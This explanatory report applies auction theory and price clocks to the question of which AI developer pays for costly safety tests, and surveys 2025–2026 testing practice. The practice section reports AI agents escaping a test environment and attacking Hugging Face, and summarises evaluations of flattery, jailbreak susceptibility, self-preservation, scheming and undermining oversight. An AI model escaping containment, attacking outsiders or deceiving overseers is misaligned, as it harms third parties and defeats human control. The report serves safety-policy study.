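# Price clocks for coordinating costly safety tests among AI developers

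## Costly safety tests with private costs and secret results

A price clock is a publicly announced price that moves in one direction until somebody acts on it. Auctioneers lower such a price to sell goods, and security researchers have proposed raising one to reward people who report software flaws. Either kind might also help AI developers decide which of them pays for a safety test, and when. A safety test here means a costly investigation that shows whether an AI system, a component of one or a safeguard has a dangerous property.

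Developers have reason to care about one another's tests because their systems share parts and weaknesses. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), AI failures may carry over from one model or system to another, and a flaw in one system often affects others along the supply chain. The paper recommends disclosure centres that route reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its model Llama 3.3. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a reporting system for AI flaws, points out that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several AI systems. Before anyone can report a flaw, somebody has to pay to look for it, and each developer may hope that another will.

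### Two developers and one component

Two hypothetical companies, Ash and Birch, build products on the same openly available model. There is a one in ten chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. If the flaw is discovered only after release, it will cost each company $5 million, but a test would reveal it in time to fix it. Knowing the test result is therefore worth 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000, to each company. Ash could run the test for $300,000 and Birch for $400,000.

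Each of the last two figures is a private cost, which only that company knows. The finding is a secret result, which only the company that pays for the test sees unless it chooses to share it. If Ash tests and tells Birch, the two together gain 2 × $500,000 − $300,000 = $700,000, and no other arrangement would gain them more.

Now suppose that neither company shares. Each still comes out ahead by testing for itself, Ash by $200,000 and Birch by $100,000, so both test. Their joint gain is

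2 × $500,000 − $300,000 − $400,000 = $300,000.

Birch has paid for a duplicated test, which is a test that a second party buys even though the first party's result would have been enough. The strategies that led to this still form an equilibrium, meaning that no party expects to gain by changing only its own strategy.

A rule that obliges whoever tests to publish the result would end the duplication, but it would also give each company a reason to wait. If Birch believes that Ash will not move, Birch does best to test, since a gain of $100,000 beats nothing, and Ash gets the finding free. The more expensive party has then done the work:

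2 × $500,000 − $400,000 = $600,000.

That is $100,000 less than the two could have had. Ash could admit that it can test more cheaply, but then it might have to pay for the test.

Both companies may also wait, in which case nobody tests and the gain is zero. A skipped test, one that nobody runs although its total benefit exceeds the lowest available cost, can happen without any waiting too. Raise the two costs to $600,000 and $700,000, and neither company can recover its outlay from its own $500,000. The gain they forgo is

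2 × $500,000 − $600,000 = $400,000.

Game theorists call the waiting problem the volunteer's dilemma. Everybody benefits if at least one person pays, but each would prefer that someone else did. Suppose that both costs are $300,000, that both companies know this, and that each decides at random whether to test. A company will randomise only if testing and waiting have the same expected payoff. Testing yields a certain $200,000, which is the $500,000 benefit minus the cost. Waiting yields $500,000 if the other company tests and nothing otherwise, so the other must test with probability 0.4. The chance that neither tests is therefore 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. With ten companies, by the same reasoning, each tests about 5.5 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody tests rises to about 57 per cent.

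Experiments support only part of this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes research showing that each person becomes less likely to pay as the group grows, but researchers have typically not found that larger groups are less likely to have a payer. A large number of developers is therefore a weaker reason to expect a skipped test than the equilibrium calculation suggests.

### Values, welfare and the first best

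Developers may gain the same amount from a safety test or different amounts. In auction theory, an item has a common value when it is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, and private values when each bidder has its own. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives the example of energy companies bidding for the right to extract natural gas. The size of the reservoir is a common value, while the cost of extraction is private because it depends on each company's technology. The paper also describes diamond dealers who could all judge a rough stone better by pooling their estimates, but who each prefer to keep their own estimate secret.

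Ash and Birch are in the common-value case with private costs. The finding will either save each of them $5 million or save neither of them anything. They would be in the private-values case if Ash were building a medical assistant and Birch a coding tool, and each had to test the model inside its own product to learn what the model was worth to it. Birch would then learn little from Ash's test, and a second test would not necessarily be a duplicate.

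Procedures for deciding who tests can be compared by welfare, which is the participants' total value minus all testing costs. Payments among the participants and the organiser cancel out, so welfare is still $700,000 if Birch pays Ash $150,000 for a copy of the report. The first best is the highest expected welfare that a planner could achieve if it knew everything the participants know before testing. For Ash and Birch, it is also $700,000.

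With private values the first best may call for a sequence of tests. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, retell an example from the economist Martin Weitzman, in which a searcher may keep one prize from two closed boxes and must open a box before taking what is in it. Box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal chance. Box B costs 20 and holds 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. The best plan opens B first and turns to A only if B is empty, for an expected gain of

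0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 77.5 − 20 − 0.8 × 15 = 78.

Always opening both boxes yields 75. The planner starts with the riskier box and usually pays for two inspections, which is right when each inspection reveals something different.

A welfare bound is a share of the first best that every equilibrium of a stated model is guaranteed to reach. Secret testing by Ash and Birch yields $300,000 of a possible $700,000, or about 43 per cent, so no higher bound can hold for an arrangement that leaves them in that position. The main theoretical result on descending clocks is a welfare bound. In *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) study buyers who must pay to inspect an object before they can take it. They prove that every equilibrium of a descending-price sale reaches at least 1 − 1/e (where e is the base of natural logarithms), or about 63 per cent, of the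 first best.

### How the two clocks run

A descending-price clock, also called a Dutch auction, works as follows in their model.

1. The seller starts the clock at a price higher than anyone would pay.
2. The price falls continuously, in public view.
3. At any moment a bidder may pay its own inspection cost and learn what the object is worth to it. Rivals see neither the inspection nor the result.
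4. The first bidder to claim the object pays the price then showing, and the sale ends.

Suppose a bidder inspects the object when the clock is at $600,000. If the object turns out to be worth $900,000, the bidder claims it immediately. If it is worth $450,000, the bidder waits for the price to fall further, perhaps to $350,000, and claims it then unless someone else already has. If it is worth nothing, the bidder stays silent, and the others see only that the price is still falling.

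A bidder who waits can get a lower price but is more likely to lose the object to someone else. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) says that bidders usually wait until the price falls below what the object is worth to them, and that a fast clock can let a quick bidder win over a slower one who values the object more. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the question of speed by treating inspection as instantaneous. For a safety test that takes weeks, the clock would have to run slowly enough to allow for the test, or stop while a bidder tests.

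The advantage of a falling price is that a bidder knows the most it would have to pay for the object before it spends money on an inspection. In an ordinary auction with rising bids, a bidder that inspects early cannot tell how high its rivals will push the price, and it may pay for the inspection and then lose the object. When the price is falling, a bidder that inspects now can have the object for the current price or less, provided it claims the object straight away. Each bidder can therefore wait until the price is low enough to make an inspection worthwhile, at or below what Kleinberg and colleagues call its strike price. If another bidder claims the object before then, the bidder that waited has spent nothing.

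The counterpart for buying a service is a clock that raises the reward over time. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a version that Stuart Schechter had proposed for finding security flaws in software before its release.

1. The software's producer offers a small reward for a new flaw.
2. The reward grows with time for as long as nobody claims it.
3. A tester who has found a flaw may report it immediately or hold it back while the reward grows, at the risk that another tester reports it first.
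4. A trusted third party checks the report, the first reporter collects the reward, and the reward drops back to its starting level for the next flaw.

A sponsor could also run the clock for the task itself and stop it as soon as somebody agrees to do the test. Suppose two outside laboratories have costs of $300,000 and $400,000, and the reward starts at zero and grows by $10,000 a day. The cheaper laboratory breaks even on day 30. It may wait longer to make a profit, but after day 40 the other laboratory can also take the test at a profit.

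When the clock stops as soon as a laboratory accepts the test, only that laboratory spends money on it. Schechter's clock runs until someone delivers a finding, so several testers can do the same work at the same time, and only the first to deliver is paid. A tester who looks carefully and finds nothing also goes unpaid, even though a clean result may be what the developers wanted to know.

The names can be confusing, because "descending auction" means something different in procurement. *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (2025) describes a version in which the buyer starts with a high offer to every seller and lowers it step by step. Sellers compete by accepting each cut or freezing their price for good. On a rising-reward clock, the offer starts too low for any seller to accept and rises until one takes it.

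### From a sale to a safety test

The table translates the sale model into safety testing. The descending clock column describes a case in which the owner of a component offers one exclusive licence and a developer must test the component before taking the licence. The rising reward has a separate column because the developer receives money instead of paying it.

| | Sale in the auction model | Safety test, descending price | Safety test, rising reward |
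|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One object | One exclusive licence to a component | One testing task, or one finding |
| Claim | Taking the object at the current price | Taking the licence at the current price | Accepting the task or delivering the finding |
| Value | What the object is worth to the bidder | What the licence is worth to the developer, given what the test shows | The reward, plus the tester's own use of the finding |
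| Inspection cost | Cost of learning the object's worth | Cost of the safety test | Cost of the safety test |
| Price | Falls until someone claims | Falls until someone claims | Rises until someone accepts or delivers |
| Who receives the money | The seller | The component's owner | The tester |

The first row of the translation is an imperfect fit because the model's item can go to only one winner, while a safety finding can serve everyone at once. If only Ash may use the component and what it has learned about it, the best a planner can achieve is $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000. A guarantee of 63 per cent of that sum is about $126,000, or only 18 per cent of the $700,000 that Ash and Birch could gain from one shared test. The bound may therefore hold even when most of the possible gain is lost because the finding is not shared.

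Allowing more winners does not solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result extends to selling several identical items, but each winner still has to inspect for itself. Giving Ash and Birch a licence each would bring back the duplicate test, which costs $300,000. An organiser could instead require the winner to publish its finding, but each developer would then have a reason to let the other claim the licence.

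Kleinberg and colleagues wrote their theory for sales, and searches of the research literature and the web found no published proposal or trial that applies a descending clock to AI safety tests. Using one for safety tests therefore means adapting their theory, which leaves gaps. In related work, *Hybrid Stackelberg Game and Diffusion-based Auction for Two-tier Agentic AI Task Offloading* (2025) uses a pair of clocks, one for buyers and one for sellers, to allocate the computing tasks of AI agents.

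The closest published work on safety is an auction without a clock, which Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator would set a minimum level of safety, test every model that developers submit and bar those that fall short. It would then pair the rest at random and reward the safer model in each pair. This is an all-pay auction because every developer bears the cost of making its model safer, whether or not it wins. Bornstein and colleagues report that in their experiments the auction raised safety by more than 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent, compared with a minimum standard alone. The auction gives developers a reason to build safer models, but each developer evaluates its own model and the regulator evaluates it again on separate data. The auction therefore does not address which developer should pay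 for a test that would serve several.

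## How AI developers tested and shared results in 2025 and 2026

Much of the safety testing of advanced AI models takes place inside the companies that build them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that this was still so in November 2026 and describes in-house programmes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company that runs a test pays for it, sees the result first and decides how much to publish. A rival whose model has the same weakness may have to pay for its own test or go without one.

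### Outside testers and what they cost

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For o3, released in 2025, it worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and the private organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

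Several testers can test one model without repeating each other's work. The US standards agency NIST reports that when the two government institutes tested OpenAI's earlier model o1 in 2024, each ran its own tests to complement the other's. Both gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release.

Sometimes a developer wants the same test done twice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that a repeat can expose a mistake in the original test or show that a model's answers change with small changes in wording. Testers mostly repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. These repeats add information that needless duplication does not, but they still take a lot of staff time and computing power, and an exact repeat may be impossible if it would expose the developer's trade secrets.

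Few published figures cover the full cost of a safety test, and one of the clearest covers only an ingredient. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, his company would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing began. Testers could then use the same flaws on every developer's models, so if one developer paid for them alone, its rivals could use them without paying.

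Testers also have limited time and access. Some told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks to test before a release, and that several testers often share one connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work to a high standard. A rising-reward clock needs at least two qualified laboratories, because a laboratory with no qualified competitor can wait while the reward rises for as long as the sponsor allows.

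### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) covered Anthropic's models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covered OpenAI's.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that were already on sale, through the interface any developer can use. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could run its tests, but each still had far less access to the other's models than to its own. Anthropic's researchers could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with the interface their tools best supported.

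Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its researchers had an AI agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models to check for flattery of users, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. They judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3, including Anthropic's, flattered users to some degree.

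OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on four subjects.

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well at putting their operator's instructions ahead of a user's. On one test of guarding a secret password, both matched o3's perfect score.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety training less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- **False statements.** They declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in these tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up.
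- **Scheming.** Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

Both reports warn against exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. The exchange is somewhat encouraging on the question of who should pay for a test, because each company had already built its tests and OpenAI found its own fairly straightforward to run on Anthropic's models. The results were mostly about one company's products, but the testing methods could serve everybody. Anthropic was also releasing some of its test materials for other developers to use.

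Anthropic did its testing in June and early July. It exchanged results with OpenAI before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but other developers waited about seven weeks for the reports. By then, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither report covered.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later cited the breach as evidence that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

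OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR published an outside investigation on 26 August. Other developers heard about the attack within days because Hugging Face went public, but they waited about six weeks for an independent account of how the agents had behaved. If an evaluation reveals something dangerous but harms no outsider, the developer may be the only one who can report it.

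Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the investigation, with two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much less reliable than that of human researchers.

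Other companies' evaluations may have similar problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions of similar misbehaviour after the breach, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Similar incidents do not necessarily have the same cause. If the causes differ, each developer may still have to pay for its own investigation.

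Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer earlier testing, but the conclusion is supported by the fact that the agents did their damage before any release. A clock that started only when a model was ready for sale would therefore have started too late.

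### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in independent evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones and one of the four assessors, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

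| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff the assessors may interview |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
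| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower in scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce has promised to publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits affected its conclusions.

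Under these terms, much of what Transluce finds may stay within OpenAI. If Transluce discovers a dangerous property in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public report cannot mention it, so a rival building a similar model learns nothing from the result. Findings about released models may also be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessors. Such a delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers. But if a flaw in Ash's product also affects Birch, Birch stays exposed while Ash makes its repairs, unless somebody warns Birch privately.

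Several researchers objected that Altman had promised more. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of the pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

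METR has also evaluated several developers at once, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report, from which the companies could withhold confidential information. METR could therefore compare the developers and notice if two had the same weakness, even though no developer could read another's private report.

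### Audits, pledges and a pooled fund

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which outside auditors routinely verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. Level 1, an audit of a particular system over a limited time, is the best that the industry does now, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. At level 2, which the paper recommends that the leading companies reach soon, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

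They recommend standard terms of engagement, which would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor and make one developer's results easier for another to rely on. They also recommend that an audit finding lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. A finding about a shared component could then expire before a second developer had a chance to use it.

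The framework is a proposal, and the pledges by Amodei and Altman were public statements, so neither is binding. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce binds only those two organizations.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that month that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited its accord commitments when it announced its four assessors.

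None of this settles who should pay. A tester that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to go easy on it. In Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the remedy is a common fund. Each leading AI company would pay in a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to

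0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, up to 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

Koivula and Tlaie note that this is close to the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund, under an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also rotate assessors that work with only one company, so that they do not become too dependent on that company.

The fund would remove one cause of the waiting problem in the first section. Ash and Birch would both have paid already, so neither could save money by leaving a test to the other. Someone would still have to decide which tests are worth buying, which laboratory can do each one most cheaply and which developers may see the result. The fund could use a rising reward to find the cheapest laboratory, though Koivula and Tlaie do not suggest this. Their plan is also still a proposal. A voluntary fund would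 have a free-rider problem, because a company could benefit from the published findings without contributing.

### What competitors may agree on

Plans of this kind may require competitors to talk to one another, and American antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about this test can deter companies even from collaborations that a court would allow. He suggests that this uncertainty may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though neither company gives that reason in its report.

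Coordinated pausing is the hardest case. Developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would stop developing models of that type until they had dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could see it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, one of the clearest violations of the Sherman Act. Holland & Knight raises the same concern about agreements to slow AI development.

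Sharing technical findings is safer. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends that competitors be much more careful about sharing information on prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans than about sharing such technical information. The 2014 statement leaves open whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. By that reasoning, Ash could tell Birch about a flaw in the shared component at fairly low risk, but telling Birch its testing costs or planned release date would be riskier.

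A price clock would reveal some of the riskier information. If a rising reward stopped at $310,000 because Ash had accepted the task, Birch could infer that Ash's cost was probably below that figure. If the test concerned an unreleased model, the date might hint at Ash's launch plans. An organiser could keep Ash's name secret, but not the price at which a public clock had stopped. Having outside laboratories bid instead would avoid much of this problem, because the clock would reveal their costs rather than those of competing developers.

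Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, fears that established companies would use new regulation together with an exemption to keep out challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

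Felstead describes several legal routes. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also extend the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI risks. Without new legislation, the two agencies could bring back the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in December 2024 and add explicit protection for AI safety research.

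Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One raised a problem that guidance might not solve, which is that a Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably prevents courts and agencies from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind, such as safety. On that view, developers would have to defend a joint pause based on its effects on competition, and showing that it made the world safer would not be enough.

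Companies can already describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department explains how it would apply the law to that plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and keep their decisions independent. For a shared safety test, that would mean developers exchange the technical finding but each decides for itself whether and when to release its model.

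## A rare finding and many possible testers

The pledges and pilots of 2025 and 2026 leave open which developer should test first and when the others can stop. Both questions matter most when a good result is rare and many developers could look for it. Suppose the owner of a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, will license it to only one company, and hundreds of developers might want the licence. In this private-values case, each developer must test the safeguard inside its own product to learn what it is worth there, and for most it will be worth nothing.

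### The strike price of a test

The two boxes from the first section can stand for two developers, A and B, that want the licence. A's test costs 15 and reveals a value of 55 or 100 with equal probability. B's test costs 20 and reveals a value of 240 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Before paying for a test, each developer needs to know the highest licence price it could accept.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this limit the strike price, the highest guaranteed purchase price at which paying for the test is still worthwhile. If the test costs c and the licence turns out to be worth v, the strike price σ solves

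E[(v − σ)⁺] = c.

Here E is the expected value, and (v − σ)⁺ is v − σ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The left-hand side is a developer's expected gain from testing and then buying the licence at σ only if it is worth more than σ. For A, 0.5 × (100 − σ) = 15, so σ = 70. For B, 0.2 × (240 − σ) = 20, so σ = 140.

The name comes from finance, where a call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike price. Suppose B does not want to risk 20 on a test that will probably fail. It could sell an investor, for 20, the right to whatever the licence turns out to be worth above 140. The investor would receive 100 with probability 0.2, or 20 on average, which is a fair return. B would then have recovered the cost of its test and would keep the covered call value

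κ = min(v, σ),

the smaller of its actual value and its strike price. For B this is 140 with probability 0.2 and otherwise zero. For A it is 55 or 70 with equal chance.

The arrangement works only if B takes the licence whenever it finds a value above 140. If B found 240 and a rival then outbid it, the investor would get nothing for its 20. A developer that always takes the licence in such cases "exercises in the money", in the language of options. Only some ways of selling the licence make this possible.

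### Weitzman's rule

Strike prices also show who should test first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best plan for a single searcher with many closed boxes. He called σ the reservation price. His rule has two parts.

1. The next test goes to the untested option with the highest strike price.
2. The search stops when the best value found exceeds every remaining strike price.

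This is why the best plan in the first section started with B: its strike price is 140, and A's is only 70.

A developer's strike price depends only on its own costs and chances. Ten developers could test in more than 3.6 million orders, but a planner needs only their ten strike prices to pick the best order.

Outcomes below the strike price do not affect it. If A's worse result were 0 instead of 55, its strike price would still be 70. A test is worth running now rather than later because it might end the search, and only a high value can do that. Weitzman concluded that searchers should look early at options with a low probability of success and a high payoff, even if they are more likely to end up choosing a safer option.

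When a test either fails or reveals a fixed value R with probability p, the strike price is

σ = R − c/p.

If R is the same for everyone, the developer with the best chance of success per dollar goes first. If R varies but everyone has the same expected net gain, pR − c, the developer with the smallest chance of success goes first.

Safety tests also take time, and Weitzman's original version of the example accounts for this. Option A takes one period and option B takes two, with interest at 10 per cent per period. Under his formula, the strike prices fall to about 56 for A and 58 for B. B still goes first, but narrowly, since the best plan starting with B is worth 56.3 and the best plan starting with A is worth 55.9. A slower test therefore needs a larger possible payoff to go first.

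### Why no procedure can do better

Covered call values put an upper limit on welfare under any procedure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this in three steps. For each developer, let T be 1 if it tests and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if it gets the licence and 0 otherwise. The developer then contributes Wv − Tc to welfare.

1. A developer decides whether to test before it knows v, so T is independent of v. By the definition of σ, the expected cost E[Tc] therefore equals E[T(v − σ)⁺].
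2. A developer must test in order to get the licence, so W is never larger than T. Replacing T with W in the cost term can only raise the total:

   E[Wv − Tc] = E[Wv − T(v − σ)⁺] ≤ E[W(v − (v − σ)⁺)] = E[Wκ].

3. Only one developer can get the licence. Adding up Wκ over all developers therefore gives at most the largest κ among them, and expected welfare cannot exceed E[max κ].

The limit therefore applies to the first best too, and Weitzman's rule reaches it. A developer that finds a value above its own strike price always gets the licence, because every remaining strike price is at least as low, so step 2 loses nothing. The licence also always goes to the developer with the highest covered call value. For A and B, as Beyhaghi and Cai calculate, the limit is

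0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 70) = 78,

exactly what the best plan gained in the first section.

Many safety tests start with a cheap screen and continue only if the result looks promising. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the proof to such tests, provided that a developer completes every stage before taking the licence. Each stage has its own strike price, based on the remaining costs, and the covered call value is the lowest price in the sequence.

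Step 1 fails if one developer's result reveals something about another's value, as it would for a flaw in a shared component. A developer might then test because of what it had learned from a rival, so its decision would no longer be independent of v. Weitzman noted that his model leaves out correlated rewards. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when rewards are correlated, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a constant fraction of what the best fixed order of tests would gain.

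### One success in a hundred

Suppose that many identical developers want the licence. Each test costs $0.9 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of showing that the licence is worth $100 million. Otherwise, the licence is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove their result for a prize that grows without limit. The figures below illustrate the same pattern but do not come from their paper.

If the developers test one at a time and stop at the first success, they need 100 tests on average. In millions of dollars, they gain

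100 − 100 × 0.9 = 10,

which is also the strike price, 100 − 0.9/0.01. To get close to 10 they need a large supply of testers. With n developers the expected gain is 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), or about 6.3 with 100 developers and 9.9 with 500.

If k developers all test at once, the expected gain is

100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) − 0.9k.

The eleventh test adds 0.904 to the expected value, slightly more than it costs. The twelfth would add 0.895, which is less than it costs. The best simultaneous plan therefore has 11 tests and gains about 0.57, less than 6 per cent of what testing in turn can achieve. If all 11 failed, an untested developer could still take the licence and test it afterwards, which would add another 0.09.

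The same 11 developers would gain about 1.05 by testing in turn, because they could stop after a success and save the cost of the remaining tests. The rest of the loss arises because there is about a nine in ten chance that all 11 tests fail, and a simultaneous plan has no second round. More tests in the first round would not help, since each extra test would cost more than it added.

The loss depends heavily on how a test's cost compares with its expected value, which is 1 here. Simultaneous testing keeps about 31 per cent of the possible gain when a test costs 0.5, 5 per cent when it costs 0.9 and 0.5 per cent when it costs 0.99, according to the formula Kleinberg and colleagues derive for very large prizes.

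The loss from poor sequencing also depends on the number of developers. Five developers would gain 0.49 by testing one at a time and 0.40 by all testing simultaneously. In an example like this one, poor sequencing would therefore waste little for the few companies that build the most advanced models. The large losses occur when hundreds of companies could use the same component.

Testing one at a time may also be too slow. If each test took two weeks, 100 tests would take almost four years. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a real market would have to balance order against speed, perhaps by proceeding in stages. In this example, rounds of ten simultaneous tests would find a success after about 21 weeks on average, about a tenth of the time that testing one at a time would take. They would gain about 5.9, which is more than half of the possible gain.

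### Rising prices and one-by-one bargaining

In the example above, an auction with rising bids can solve the problem because it lets developers watch one another. The developers test in an agreed order as the auction opens, the first to find 100 stays in, and everyone else drops out. This is an equilibrium, and it achieves the highest possible gain.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a small change can ruin it. In an example that follows the method in their proof, a test costs 99.995. Half of the developers would find the licence worth 0.01, one in 100 would find it worth 10,000, and the rest would find it worth nothing. The strike price is 0.5, and with enough developers the best plan gains nearly 0.5.

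A developer that tests early and stays in the auction has probably found that a licence is worth only 0.01 to it. The others cannot tell whether it found a higher value until the price passes 0.01 and the developers with the low value drop out. But a licence is worth 100.005 on average to an untested developer, only 0.01 more than the test costs, so once the price has passed 0.01, an untested developer expects to lose money even if it is certain to win. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no developer waits that long to test.

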